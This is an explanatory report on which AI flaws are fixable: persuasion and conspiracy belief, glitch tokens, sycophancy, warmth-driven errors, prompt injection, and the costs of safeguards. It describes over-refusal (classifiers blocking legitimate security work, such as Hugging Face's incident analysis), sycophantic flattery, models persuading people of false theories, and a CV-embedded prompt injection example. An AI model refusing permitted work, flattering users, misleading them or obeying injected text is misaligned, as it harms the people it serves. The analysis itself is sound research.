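The reward model is a second model that predicts how much each possible reply will change the participant's mind. At every turn the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Few methods could optimise for persuasion more directly, but this one added little to the persuasiveness of commercial models, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar for the selection to matter much.

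Each of these additions alone accounted for at most 30% of the effect. Combining the most persuasive options raised the effect from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9, so the average condition already had about 60% of the maximum. The share without any additions is probably a little lower, because the average includes some conditions with special training or instructions. Between 60% and 90% of a model's measured persuasiveness probably comes with general ability, and the rest comes from additions that a developer or user could leave out.

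GPT-4o's post-training is hard to classify. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which probably took several times as much computing power to train. But the share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. OpenAI may have been trying only to make the model's answers fuller and more helpful. If so, the gain in persuasiveness came from ordinary product development and should count as part of the model's general ability, although a developer who tested the model's accuracy when it was persuading people could have noticed the drop.

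The estimate is also limited because the models in every row had instructions to persuade. It measures what a model can do when asked to persuade, and is much weaker evidence of how far an ordinary answer to an ordinary question changes the user's opinions.

Even if developers left out the targeted part, a campaign or a fraudster with modest resources could add it to a free model. With the reward model, a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The trend for the open models predicts about the same gain from fifty times more computing power.

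### The same ability used against false beliefs

The strongest reason to want a persuasive model is that it can correct mistakes people have held for years. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence point by point. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed claims the model made and rated 99.2% of them true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

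The paper has since needed correction, but its main finding looks sound. In 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. They released corrected data in September 2026, covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

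The size of the effect is easier to dispute. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent, pointed out to Science News that most participants still believed the theory afterwards. He thought the conversations did not address the psychological needs that had drawn people to it.

Later work applied the method to other beliefs, including antisemitic conspiracy theories. The hardest test involved events so recent that few rebuttals existed. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* reports that the 1,514 participants discussed their theory with the chatbot, read a sheet of 15 facts, or discussed whether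 cats or dogs make better companions. The chatbot reduced belief even in these theories. It gave evidence, questioned people's reasoning, and acknowledged when nobody yet knew enough to draw a conclusion.

These studies could not show whether the chatbot succeeded because it was right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by having models argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about. About nine in ten of these theories were false.

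A version of GPT-4o without safeguards lowered participants' belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for it. The gap between the two effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9, so OpenAI's safeguards made no clear difference. Participants also thought the model arguing for the theory gave them more new information and was more collaborative than the one arguing against it, perhaps because it agreed with something they already half believed.

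Truth had some advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second conversation explained which claims had been false, belief fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. But users misled by a chatbot outside an experiment will not usually get that second conversation.

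### Persuading only when right

The third experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues comes close to what a developer would want. They told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on:

| | Ordinary GPT-4o | With the truth instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Belief raised, arguing for the theory | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Belief lowered, arguing against it | 12.9 | 11.0 |
| False claims, arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
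| False claims, arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |

The instruction removed about 7.3 points of misleading persuasion and at most 1.9 points of useful persuasion, an exchange rate of about 0.26 useful points lost per misleading point removed. The true rate may be close to zero, because the small drop in useful persuasion (second row) could be chance. By this measure, much of the harm is separable from the useful capability. GPT-4o evidently had enough information to distinguish many of its false claims from its true ones, but it still made the false claims when the prompt didn't tell it not to.

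The remaining 4.6 points are harder to remove. The model still used mostly true claims to move people towards theories that were mostly false. A program that checks claims one at a time will pass such a conversation, because the problem is what the model selected and left out. To do better, the model would have to judge whether the whole conclusion is true and argue less effectively when it isn't. GPT-5.2, a later model, did something like this by almost always refusing to promote the theories.

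Conspiracy theories are an easy case for that kind of judgement because the training text contains plenty of rebuttals of claims such as the one that aircraft spray mind-controlling chemicals. It contains far less about last week's shooting or a local planning dispute, so on these a model has to allow for how little information it has. One way to do this is to tell the user that evidence is missing, as the chatbot that discussed the Kirk assassination did.

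Gaps in a model's knowledge may also be uneven. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-wing ones. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that this can happen even when models are explicitly told to be truthful. A model that became less persuasive only where it detected its own errors would therefore weaken its case for some causes more than others, for reasons unrelated to their merits.

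Many political questions have no purely factual answer. Whether Britain should raise a particular tax depends partly on evidence and partly on what people value, and a skilled advocate can make an honest case for either answer. Developers can require the model's case to use true claims and mention the main objections. But to make the model persuasive only on the correct side, they would have to decide which side is correct.

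The truth instruction also works only while it is in the prompt. Someone who wants to mislead people will leave it out or write the opposite, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, not as a defence against determined misuse. A developer who wanted such a defence would have to train the model to keep to the truth, as with abstention, and then test whether it still does so when users instruct it otherwise.

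## How to tell a fixable defect from a capability-intrinsic flaw

An instruction to be truthful removed most of GPT-4o's false claims in favour of conspiracy theories, but the model could still mislead people with true ones. So one flaw can have a part that developers can fix and a part that they can't fix without making the model less useful. Six questions help to tell the two apart:

1. Does the flaw grow with general capability when nobody trains for it?
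2. Do equally capable models differ widely in it?
3. Has any intervention removed it without measured loss?
4. Does it return through general ability after removal?
5. Does the harm lie in the output or in the user's purpose?
6. If someone cites a theorem, do its premises hold for the system that people actually use?

The list as a whole is this reference's own, as are the questions about growth and about equally capable models. The question about removal follows from the definition of a separable flaw. The question about return comes from Barez and colleagues' argument that a model may rebuild deleted knowledge. The question about purpose draws on the familiar idea of dual use, that the same knowledge or skill serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The question about theorems applies a point that Kalai and colleagues make about their own result.

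Published classifications often sort flaws by other criteria. The European code of practice separates capabilities from propensities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malfunctions from malicious use. Neither distinction shows a developer how much less useful a fix would make the model.

### What the answers show, and how they mislead

If a flaw grows while developers are working on other things, it probably shares a cause with the improvements. Claude Opus 5's skill at finding security holes is the best example, if Anthropic really gave it no security training. But a flaw may also grow because all developers respond to the same incentive, such as benchmarks that reward guessing. A flaw that shrinks as models improve, such as giving false answers to obscure questions, may still be hard to remove from any one model.

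When two equally useful models differ widely in a flaw, the usefulness evidently doesn't require the flaw. But it is hard to establish that two models are equally useful. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, for example, matched on a broad index but not in how many factual questions they got right. If all models have a flaw to the same degree, that is only weak evidence that it is intrinsic, because most companies train their models in similar ways and could all be making the same mistake.

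Removing a flaw with no measured loss of capability is the most direct evidence that the flaw is separable, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the researchers measured. A set of exam questions can easily miss a loss that matters a great deal to virologists. An attempt that fails or reduces capability is weaker evidence that the flaw is inseparable, because the next method may be better.

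If a flaw returns because the model has worked out a deleted fact, the flaw is tied to the model's reasoning. But a flaw can also return because someone trained the model on the deleted text again, because the removal only hid the knowledge, or because the developer repeated the original mistake in the next model. Experiments on small models may miss flaws that return through reasoning.

A flaw is inseparable by use if its harm depends on the user's purpose. Sometimes the request makes that purpose clear, and a model can refuse someone who names the person he wants to poison. An output that nobody wants is more likely to be fixable, but work on adversarial examples shows that some unwanted outputs are not.

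A theorem applies only where its premises hold. The lower bound on hallucination covers calibrated models, so it doesn't show that an assistant trained to abstain must hallucinate. The flaw may still be hard to fix, because abstaining has drawbacks that the theorem doesn't cover.

The verdicts below rely most on two kinds of evidence. Successfully removing a flaw demonstrates that it is fixable, while better training can't remove a harm that depends on the user's purpose. The other answers are weaker evidence.

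### Glitch tokens

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, from less text than they use to train the model. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that the tokenizer's vocabulary can therefore contain tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. These are one common kind of glitch token, a token that can make a model respond as if the user had typed something else.

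*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons. When given "fortawesome", which is a glitch token, the model described a game about building forts.

Researchers asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters in every token in their vocabularies. Between 12% and 20% of the tokens failed at least one task. This definition of failure is broad, since 15% to 29% of the failing tokens failed only the counting task, and models also miscount letters in ordinary words.

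Glitch tokens don't become more common as models become more capable. Llama-3.1-70B had 15,878 of them and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B had 22,026, out of the same number of tokens. Closely related models also fail on different tokens. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the Llama 2 models had only about a third of their glitch tokens in common.

Taken alone, the first repair that Tang and colleagues tried would have suggested that glitch tokens are inseparable from a model's ability to read ordinary words. A tokenizer builds long tokens by merging shorter ones according to a list of rules. The repair deletes the rule that produces a glitch token, so the model receives the shorter, more familiar pieces instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, this repaired 37% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% of the normal ones, and the share of failing tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. Normal tokens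 broke because tokenizers use some glitch tokens as building blocks. In a Qwen model, for example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" left the tokenizer unable to assemble "Infrastructure".

Their second method doesn't change the tokenizer. After the tokenizer splits the text, a small program replaces each known glitch token with normal tokens that spell the same thing. The researchers choose the replacements in advance by testing several on the model. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average across the ten models. The program never replaces normal tokens, so it can't break them, and average scores on four general tests changed by at most 0.025 percentage points. In one model, about 5% of the glitch tokens couldn't be replaced because they were too short to split.

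The replacements work for only one model and tokenizer, so a developer has to repeat the search whenever either changes. Each search takes up to about two hours on eight powerful chips. Tang and colleagues, citing web forum posts, report that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. If so, it is probably because companies still build tokenizers separately from models. Nothing suggests that greater capability itself recreates the flaw. Glitch tokens are therefore the clearest example of a separable flaw among the cases considered here.

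### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should not. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, so that it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night the company changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

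The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early view was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Restoring the old version removed the additional sycophancy within days, and users lost only whatever else the update had improved, so that part of the flaw was separable from the model's useful capabilities.

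The rest is harder to remove, because many people like it. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users, and they seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI can't simply stop using people's ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

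*FIGS* (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It used 500 conversations, 390 designed to reveal sycophancy and 110 to reveal whether a model withholds validation the user deserves. The models were often sycophantic but rarely withheld deserved validation. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it made seven withhold deserved validation significantly more often.

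Kimi K3 was the exception, which suggests that this loss is not inevitable. An instruction is also a crude method, like deleting a tokenizer's rules, and training might work better. But a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still increased the failures in two of the four assistants that received it.

The right reply depends on facts the model may not have. "Trust your instincts" might help someone leaving a violent partner but harm someone who has decided to stop taking their medicine. If neither user explains the situation, the model can't give each of them the right answer. It can ask questions first, but some users will find that less supportive.

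### Warmth and accuracy

A friendly manner may also make a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, then tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

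The models' error rates rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those tests would probably have concluded that the extra warmth had no downside.

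To check whether any retraining would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Error rates then ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They concluded that the warmth was probably responsible.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. The researchers trained three small models on about 16,000 conversations from the same source, with the replies left in their original tone. Overall, these models' test scores fell about as much as those of models trained on warm versions of the replies, or more. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 points either way. The researchers mainly blame the mismatch between long chat conversations and short test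 questions, though they accept that tone matters too.

The two results may be compatible. The cold-style experiment used larger models, while Shi and colleagues used models with about 8 billion parameters, the same size as the one that lost general knowledge in the earlier study. Older versions of ChatGPT wrote the original replies and GPT-4o wrote the cold ones, so the original replies may have been worse training material for reasons unrelated to tone. Retraining on old chat logs might therefore harm small models whatever the tone, while warmth does additional harm in larger ones. Testing unaltered replies on the larger models would help to settle this, but nobody has done so.

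As a remedy, Shi and colleagues trained the small models on about 4,800 examples closer to the test tasks and matched the tone to the subject: direct for mathematics, firm when a user was wrong, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most of the losses shrank to a few points. Training on these examples with every reply made warm also did little damage on most tests, which supports their view that unsuitable training text causes much of the loss.

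On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, however, the uniformly warm models' scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. Two of the models with matched tones fell by 8 and 6 points, and the third rose by 20. These numbers are rough because the test has only 125 questions. The models with matched tones were also somewhat less warm, since the uniformly warm models had the highest empathy score in 17 of 18 comparisons. Sycophancy hardly changed. On multiple-choice questions designed to detect it, all the models still gave the sycophantic answer about 90% of the time or more.

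Much of the accuracy lost through warmth training therefore looks separable from warmth, though the evidence comes from small models. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every way of making a model warm makes it less accurate, and they suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. If therapists can be both warm and honest, warmth itself probably doesn't require inaccuracy. Warmth and accuracy may still conflict when a user wants to be comforted by agreement with something false.

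### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material a model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. Suppose a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one applicant hides an instruction in their CV to approve them for interview. If the model obeys, the applicant has taken control of part of the recruiter's system.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared prompt injection with an older flaw in websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this completely by sending their own commands and the user's text to the database separately, so that it never treats the text as a command.

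Current language models do not separate instructions from data. For example, a recruiter's instructions and an applicant's CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. For this reason, David C thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

Users sometimes want a model to follow instructions in the documents it reads, which adds to the difficulty. Someone who tells an assistant to deal with the requests in a colleague's email wants it to follow those instructions, but would not want it to obey a stranger's email that asks for a copy of the inbox. Ignoring all such instructions would make a model safer but much less useful, so it has to infer which ones the user would want it to follow.

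The question about purpose is misleading here because the recruiter doesn't want the hidden line to work, and output that is bad for the user normally suggests a fixable flaw. Comparing models can also mislead. A model that resists 99% of a fixed set of attacks may fail against the next wording, and David C points out that attackers have endless ways to rephrase. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritize the developers' instructions, marking outside text as data, or trying to detect attacks, but these methods don't remove the flaw.

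Developers can also limit the damage by giving a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading, a rule David C recommends. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email then could not use its owner's private files to answer it. This is safer, but it rules out some of the work people want assistants to do.

No theorem shows that prompt injection is unavoidable. The argument that it is rests on how current models work, and a different design might keep instructions and data apart. With known methods, though, developers can remove the flaw only by keeping untrusted text away from the model or by preventing the model from acting on that text. The flaw is therefore capability-intrinsic for assistants that read other people's documents and act on them.

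### Verdicts on eight flaws

The table adds the four cases from earlier sections. In most rows, the fixable part is a tendency or the result of one training choice, and the part that remains is an ability that somebody wants. The verdicts are based on the methods known in October 2026.

| Flaw | Verdict | What developers can fix | What remains, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | Separable | About 85% of them, with no measured loss | Tokens with no working replacement, though no useful ability seems to depend on them |
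| Sycophancy | Split | The excess from the April 2025 update, which OpenAI removed within days | Users often reward agreement, and an accuracy instruction made seven of eight models withhold deserved validation |
| Errors from warmth training | Probably mostly separable | Losses from unsuitable training text and from using a warm tone for every subject | Possibly a conflict when a user wants agreement with something false; evidence on large models is thin |
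| Prompt injection | Intrinsic in current designs | Weakness against some known attacks | Models receive instructions and data as one sequence, and users want them to follow some instructions in documents |
| Hallucination | Split | Guesses that the model has signs of being unsure about, and most invented references | Models judge their own uncertainty imperfectly, so abstaining also loses correct answers |
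| Skill at attacking software | Mostly intrinsic | Any gains from direct training on attacks, probably mainly in writing exploits | Skill at finding holes grew without deliberate training, and defenders need the same output as attackers |
| Dangerous biological knowledge | Split, but uncertain for large models | Specific facts that a model can't derive, which filters removed from small models at little measured cost | Facts that ordinary biology also needs, or that a strong model could work out |
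| Persuasiveness | Mostly intrinsic | Many false claims, and gains from training aimed at persuasion | Persuading and explaining both depend on supplying many relevant facts, and honest advocates want the same skill as dishonest ones |

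## What it costs to guard a capability left in place

A company can't remove much of its model's skill at finding security holes without making the model less useful to defenders. The usual alternative is to leave the skill in place and control who uses it and for what. These controls, called safeguards, sometimes block people who have good reasons to ask, so they also make the model less useful.

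Anthropic has published more detail than most companies about two guarded models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 is the public version of the restricted Mythos 5 and has much stronger safeguards.

### How the safeguards work

Refusal training, a part of post-training, makes the model less likely to help with harmful requests but leaves its ability to do so intact. The model still has to judge each request from the text of the conversation.

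A classifier is a separate program that decides whether to allow a request or reply. Opus 5's system card describes two stages of classifier for computer security. A small program called a probe reads the model's activations in every conversation and flags conversations that look like an attack. A language model, which is slower, then examines only the flagged conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic weighted the classifiers' training towards long tasks that Opus 5 carries out by itself, since these could allow abuse on a large scale.

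A fallback model makes a block less disruptive. When the classifiers stop a request to Opus 5 in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers by default. A programmer with a harmless question still gets help, though from a weaker model. An attacker also gets whatever help Opus 4.8's own safeguards allow.

With vetted access, the developer lifts some of the blocks for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program does this for researchers who look for vulnerabilities, and companies can also apply for permission to do penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's consent. Defenders who haven't applied still face all the blocks.

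### Where developers draw the line

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort security work into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as making ransomware, helps attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use includes penetration testing and writing exploits. Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic blocks it until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.
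- Low-risk dual use includes scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. Any block here is a mistake.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

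For Opus 5, Anthropic changed what its classifiers block. They let anyone search for vulnerabilities in source code, but block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies usually distribute. The file type is a clue to the user's purpose, because the people who can fix a program normally have its source code, while an attacker who targets a commercial product often has only the binary.

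Access to source code is an imperfect clue that a user is a defender. Attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can, and a hospital that wants to check software it has bought may have only the binary. Mowshowitz notes that a rule based on this clue favours companies that publish only binaries.

OpenAI set a similar limit on GPT-6 Astra. At its launch in September 2026, the model would review code for security and write patches, but it refused to write exploits to prove that a vulnerability was real. OpenAI planned to allow more defensive work, including such exploits and malware analysis, through an access programme called Daybreak. Until then, defenders had to do without one of the most useful ways to rule out false alarms.

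### How much harmless work the safeguards stop

An over-refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request that resembles a harmful one. Anthropic tests for over-refusals with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The table compares the results with those from Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 difficult tasks in software, science and engineering. Anthropic ran each task five times.

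| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused, model alone | 0.35% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Harmless prompts refused, with the Claude.ai instructions | 0.55% | 0.49% | 0.47% |
| Frontier-Bench calls that the classifiers blocked | Not reported | 42% | 5% |
| Frontier-Bench attempts with at least one block | Not reported | 26% | 4% |
| Frontier-Bench score | 18.7% | 33.7% | 44.4% |

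Fable 5 almost never refused a harmless prompt in Anthropic's over-refusal test. But Anthropic ran that test without the classifiers that guard the model in public use, and those classifiers blocked 42% of the model's calls on Frontier-Bench. A developer can therefore report a very low over-refusal rate for a product that often interrupts legitimate work.

The blocks probably lowered Fable 5's score, because Opus 4.8 took over the blocked calls. If the affected attempts scored as well as Opus 4.8 usually does, Fable 5 scored about 39% on the rest, so the safeguards lowered its score by about 5 points. This estimate is rough because the blocked tasks may have been unusually hard or easy, and Fable 5 did part of the work on them.

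Most users see far fewer blocks. Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards activated in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Frontier-Bench tasks are more technical than ordinary sessions, and some involve computational biology, where Fable 5 blocked almost everything at the time.

Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, which is close to the drop on Frontier-Bench. In the company's own tests, the safeguards resisted attack about as well as before. Part of the reduction in interventions came from allowing searches of source code rather than from better classifiers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol triggered no blocks on Frontier-Bench. Nobody can say whether OpenAI's safeguards were more precise or just more permissive without a test of how many harmful requests each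 company's safeguards stop.

Counts of false positives can also understate what legitimate users lose. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on something the classifier isn't meant to block. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a penetration tester, that doesn't count, because Anthropic meant to block that work. The definition affects comparisons over time. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in computer security for the next version, and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let the model look for vulnerabilities.

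A hidden safeguard may do more damage than an open refusal, because users don't know to look for help elsewhere. Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on work to develop advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company later apologised and made the restrictions visible.

### Why rare misuse makes false alarms common

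Suppose a coding assistant receives a million requests a day, and one in 10,000 comes from an attacker. Its classifier blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 1% of everyone else's. Each day it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 99% of the requests it blocks are harmless, even though it classifies 99% of all requests correctly.

Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, d the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks by mistake. Then

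share of blocked requests that are harmful = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

When attacks make up a tiny share of requests (π), the false positive rate (f) matters much more than the detection rate (d). In this example, cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would spare about 9,000 legitimate requests a day, while raising d from 99% to 100% would stop one more attack. A developer who widens the safety margin to catch that last attack could easily block thousands more harmless requests.

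Anthropic's own figures show the same effect. With the instructions it uses on Claude.ai, Opus 5 responded safely to 98.54% of harmful prompts, up from 96.34% without them, and refused 0.47% of harmless ones, up from 0.09%. (The two settings also differed slightly in how the model reasons.) That is about 22 fewer harmful answers per 1,000 harmful prompts and 4 more refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common harmful requests are. If only one in 1,000 real requests on these subjects were harmful, the instructions would cause about 170 extra refusals for each harmful answer they prevented.

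Longer tasks are more likely to trigger a false alarm, because each call is another chance for one. If each call independently had a 0.1% chance of a mistaken block, a task with 200 calls would have an 18% chance of at least one mistaken block.

In the coding example, the classifier is still worth using if preventing one attack matters more than avoiding about 100 interrupted requests, which is plausible when the fallback model can handle most of those requests. For biological weapons, many thousands of interruptions might be worth accepting. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) makes this argument for launching the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and adds that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months.

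### Hugging Face's incident response

In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI said a combination of its own models had driven the attack. Hugging Face wanted to use language models to review more than 17,000 recorded events and find out what the intruders had done.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyze the incident with leading commercial models, which meant sending them real attack commands and exploit code. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish "an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen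 passwords or attack data left the company.

Fortune reported that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Opus 5 had not come out yet, so these refusals aren't evidence of how its narrower classifiers perform. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign, so by its own policy at least some of the blocks were probably mistakes. A fallback from Fable to Opus wouldn't have helped much, since both refused.

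Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that defenders can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. He has a commercial interest in open models, but his point doesn't depend on it. The company is milder in its written account, where it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

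Mowshowitz blames Hugging Face for not getting an exemption through the Cyber Verification Program. Getting one in advance is fair advice for a large technology company, but a small firm is less likely to know about the programme before it needs it, and an application made during an attack may come too late.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued more broadly that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Anthropic accepts part of this reasoning, since for Fable 5 it aimed to block only searches for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. The argument is weaker for the most advanced skills, which perhaps no open model has yet. But blocking a skill that attackers can get elsewhere hinders legitimate users and protects very little.

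### Answers that help in part

A model can give a partial answer instead of answering in full or refusing. In 2025, OpenAI proposed training models to give safe completions, which are as helpful as safety allows and leave out details that would enable misuse.

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested how well models do this. They wrote 115 sets of prompts with help from language models. Each set has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the ambiguous one. Because the task stays the same, a change in the model's answer should reflect the user's apparent purpose. Responses score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness, but any unsafe response scores 0.

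The 20 models averaged 0.48 on the ambiguous prompts, and the best, GPT-5.4, scored 0.63. The models lost most of their points by giving unsafe answers. When a model answered both the benign and ambiguous versions of a prompt safely, its answer to the ambiguous version scored only 0.04 lower on average. A safe answer to an ambiguous request can therefore be nearly as useful as an answer to a benign one.

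Some kinds of partial answer are safer than others. Suppose somebody asks how fraudsters persuade elderly people to reveal their bank details. A model could describe their strategy in general terms, or it could change the task and give a checklist for recognising a scam call. Uppaal and colleagues found that general answers were often unsafe, because an answer without step-by-step instructions can still reveal what works. Answers were unsafe much less often when the model switched to a safer task. Models were also less consistently safe when explaining or troubleshooting than when planning, perhaps because the danger in an explanation is harder to spot.

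These scores should be read with some caution. GPT-5.4 helped write the prompts and came first, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the responses and tied for second on the overall measure. The benchmark also tests models without the classifiers a company might use alongside them.

Partial answers are most useful to people who can accept a substitute. The fraud checklist would serve a worried daughter well, but a penetration tester who needs a working exploit would get nothing from advice on installing patches and would still need vetted access.

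### Guarding compared with removal

Filtering dangerous text out of the training data causes no false alarms, and in small models it barely reduced performance outside biology. But it takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vetted researchers, and a developer would have to train the model again to restore it. A developer can apply a safeguard differently to different users and adjust it after release. In August 2026, two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules of its biology classifier and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

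For some specialists, the two approaches still have much the same effect. After the August update, Fable 5 continued to pass questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research. Much of that work is hard to tell apart from preparation for an attack. To make a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A virologist is better off with a blocked model than with a filtered one mainly because the fallback model answers her questions and she can apply for access through Anthropic's separate verification programme for life scientists.

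Opus 5 became skilled at finding vulnerabilities without deliberate training, so guarding that skill is the main option left to developers. Holding back another skill can still allow narrower safeguards. Opus 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits, and its safeguards are narrower than Fable 5's. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's classifiers raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's. If this pattern holds, safeguards will interfere more with legitimate use as models become more capable, unless classifiers improve at least as fast.

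Safeguards can be bypassed, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The response to a weakness can also harm legitimate users. On 12 June 2026, after a report of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, the American government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July. According to Anthropic, the reported weakness had exposed only routine defensive work that less capable models could also do. The company added a classifier to address the weakness, but the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

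Guards around a model also work only while the developer controls access to it. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. Filtering therefore matters most for such models.

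## How engineering, security practice and law separate defects from accepted risks

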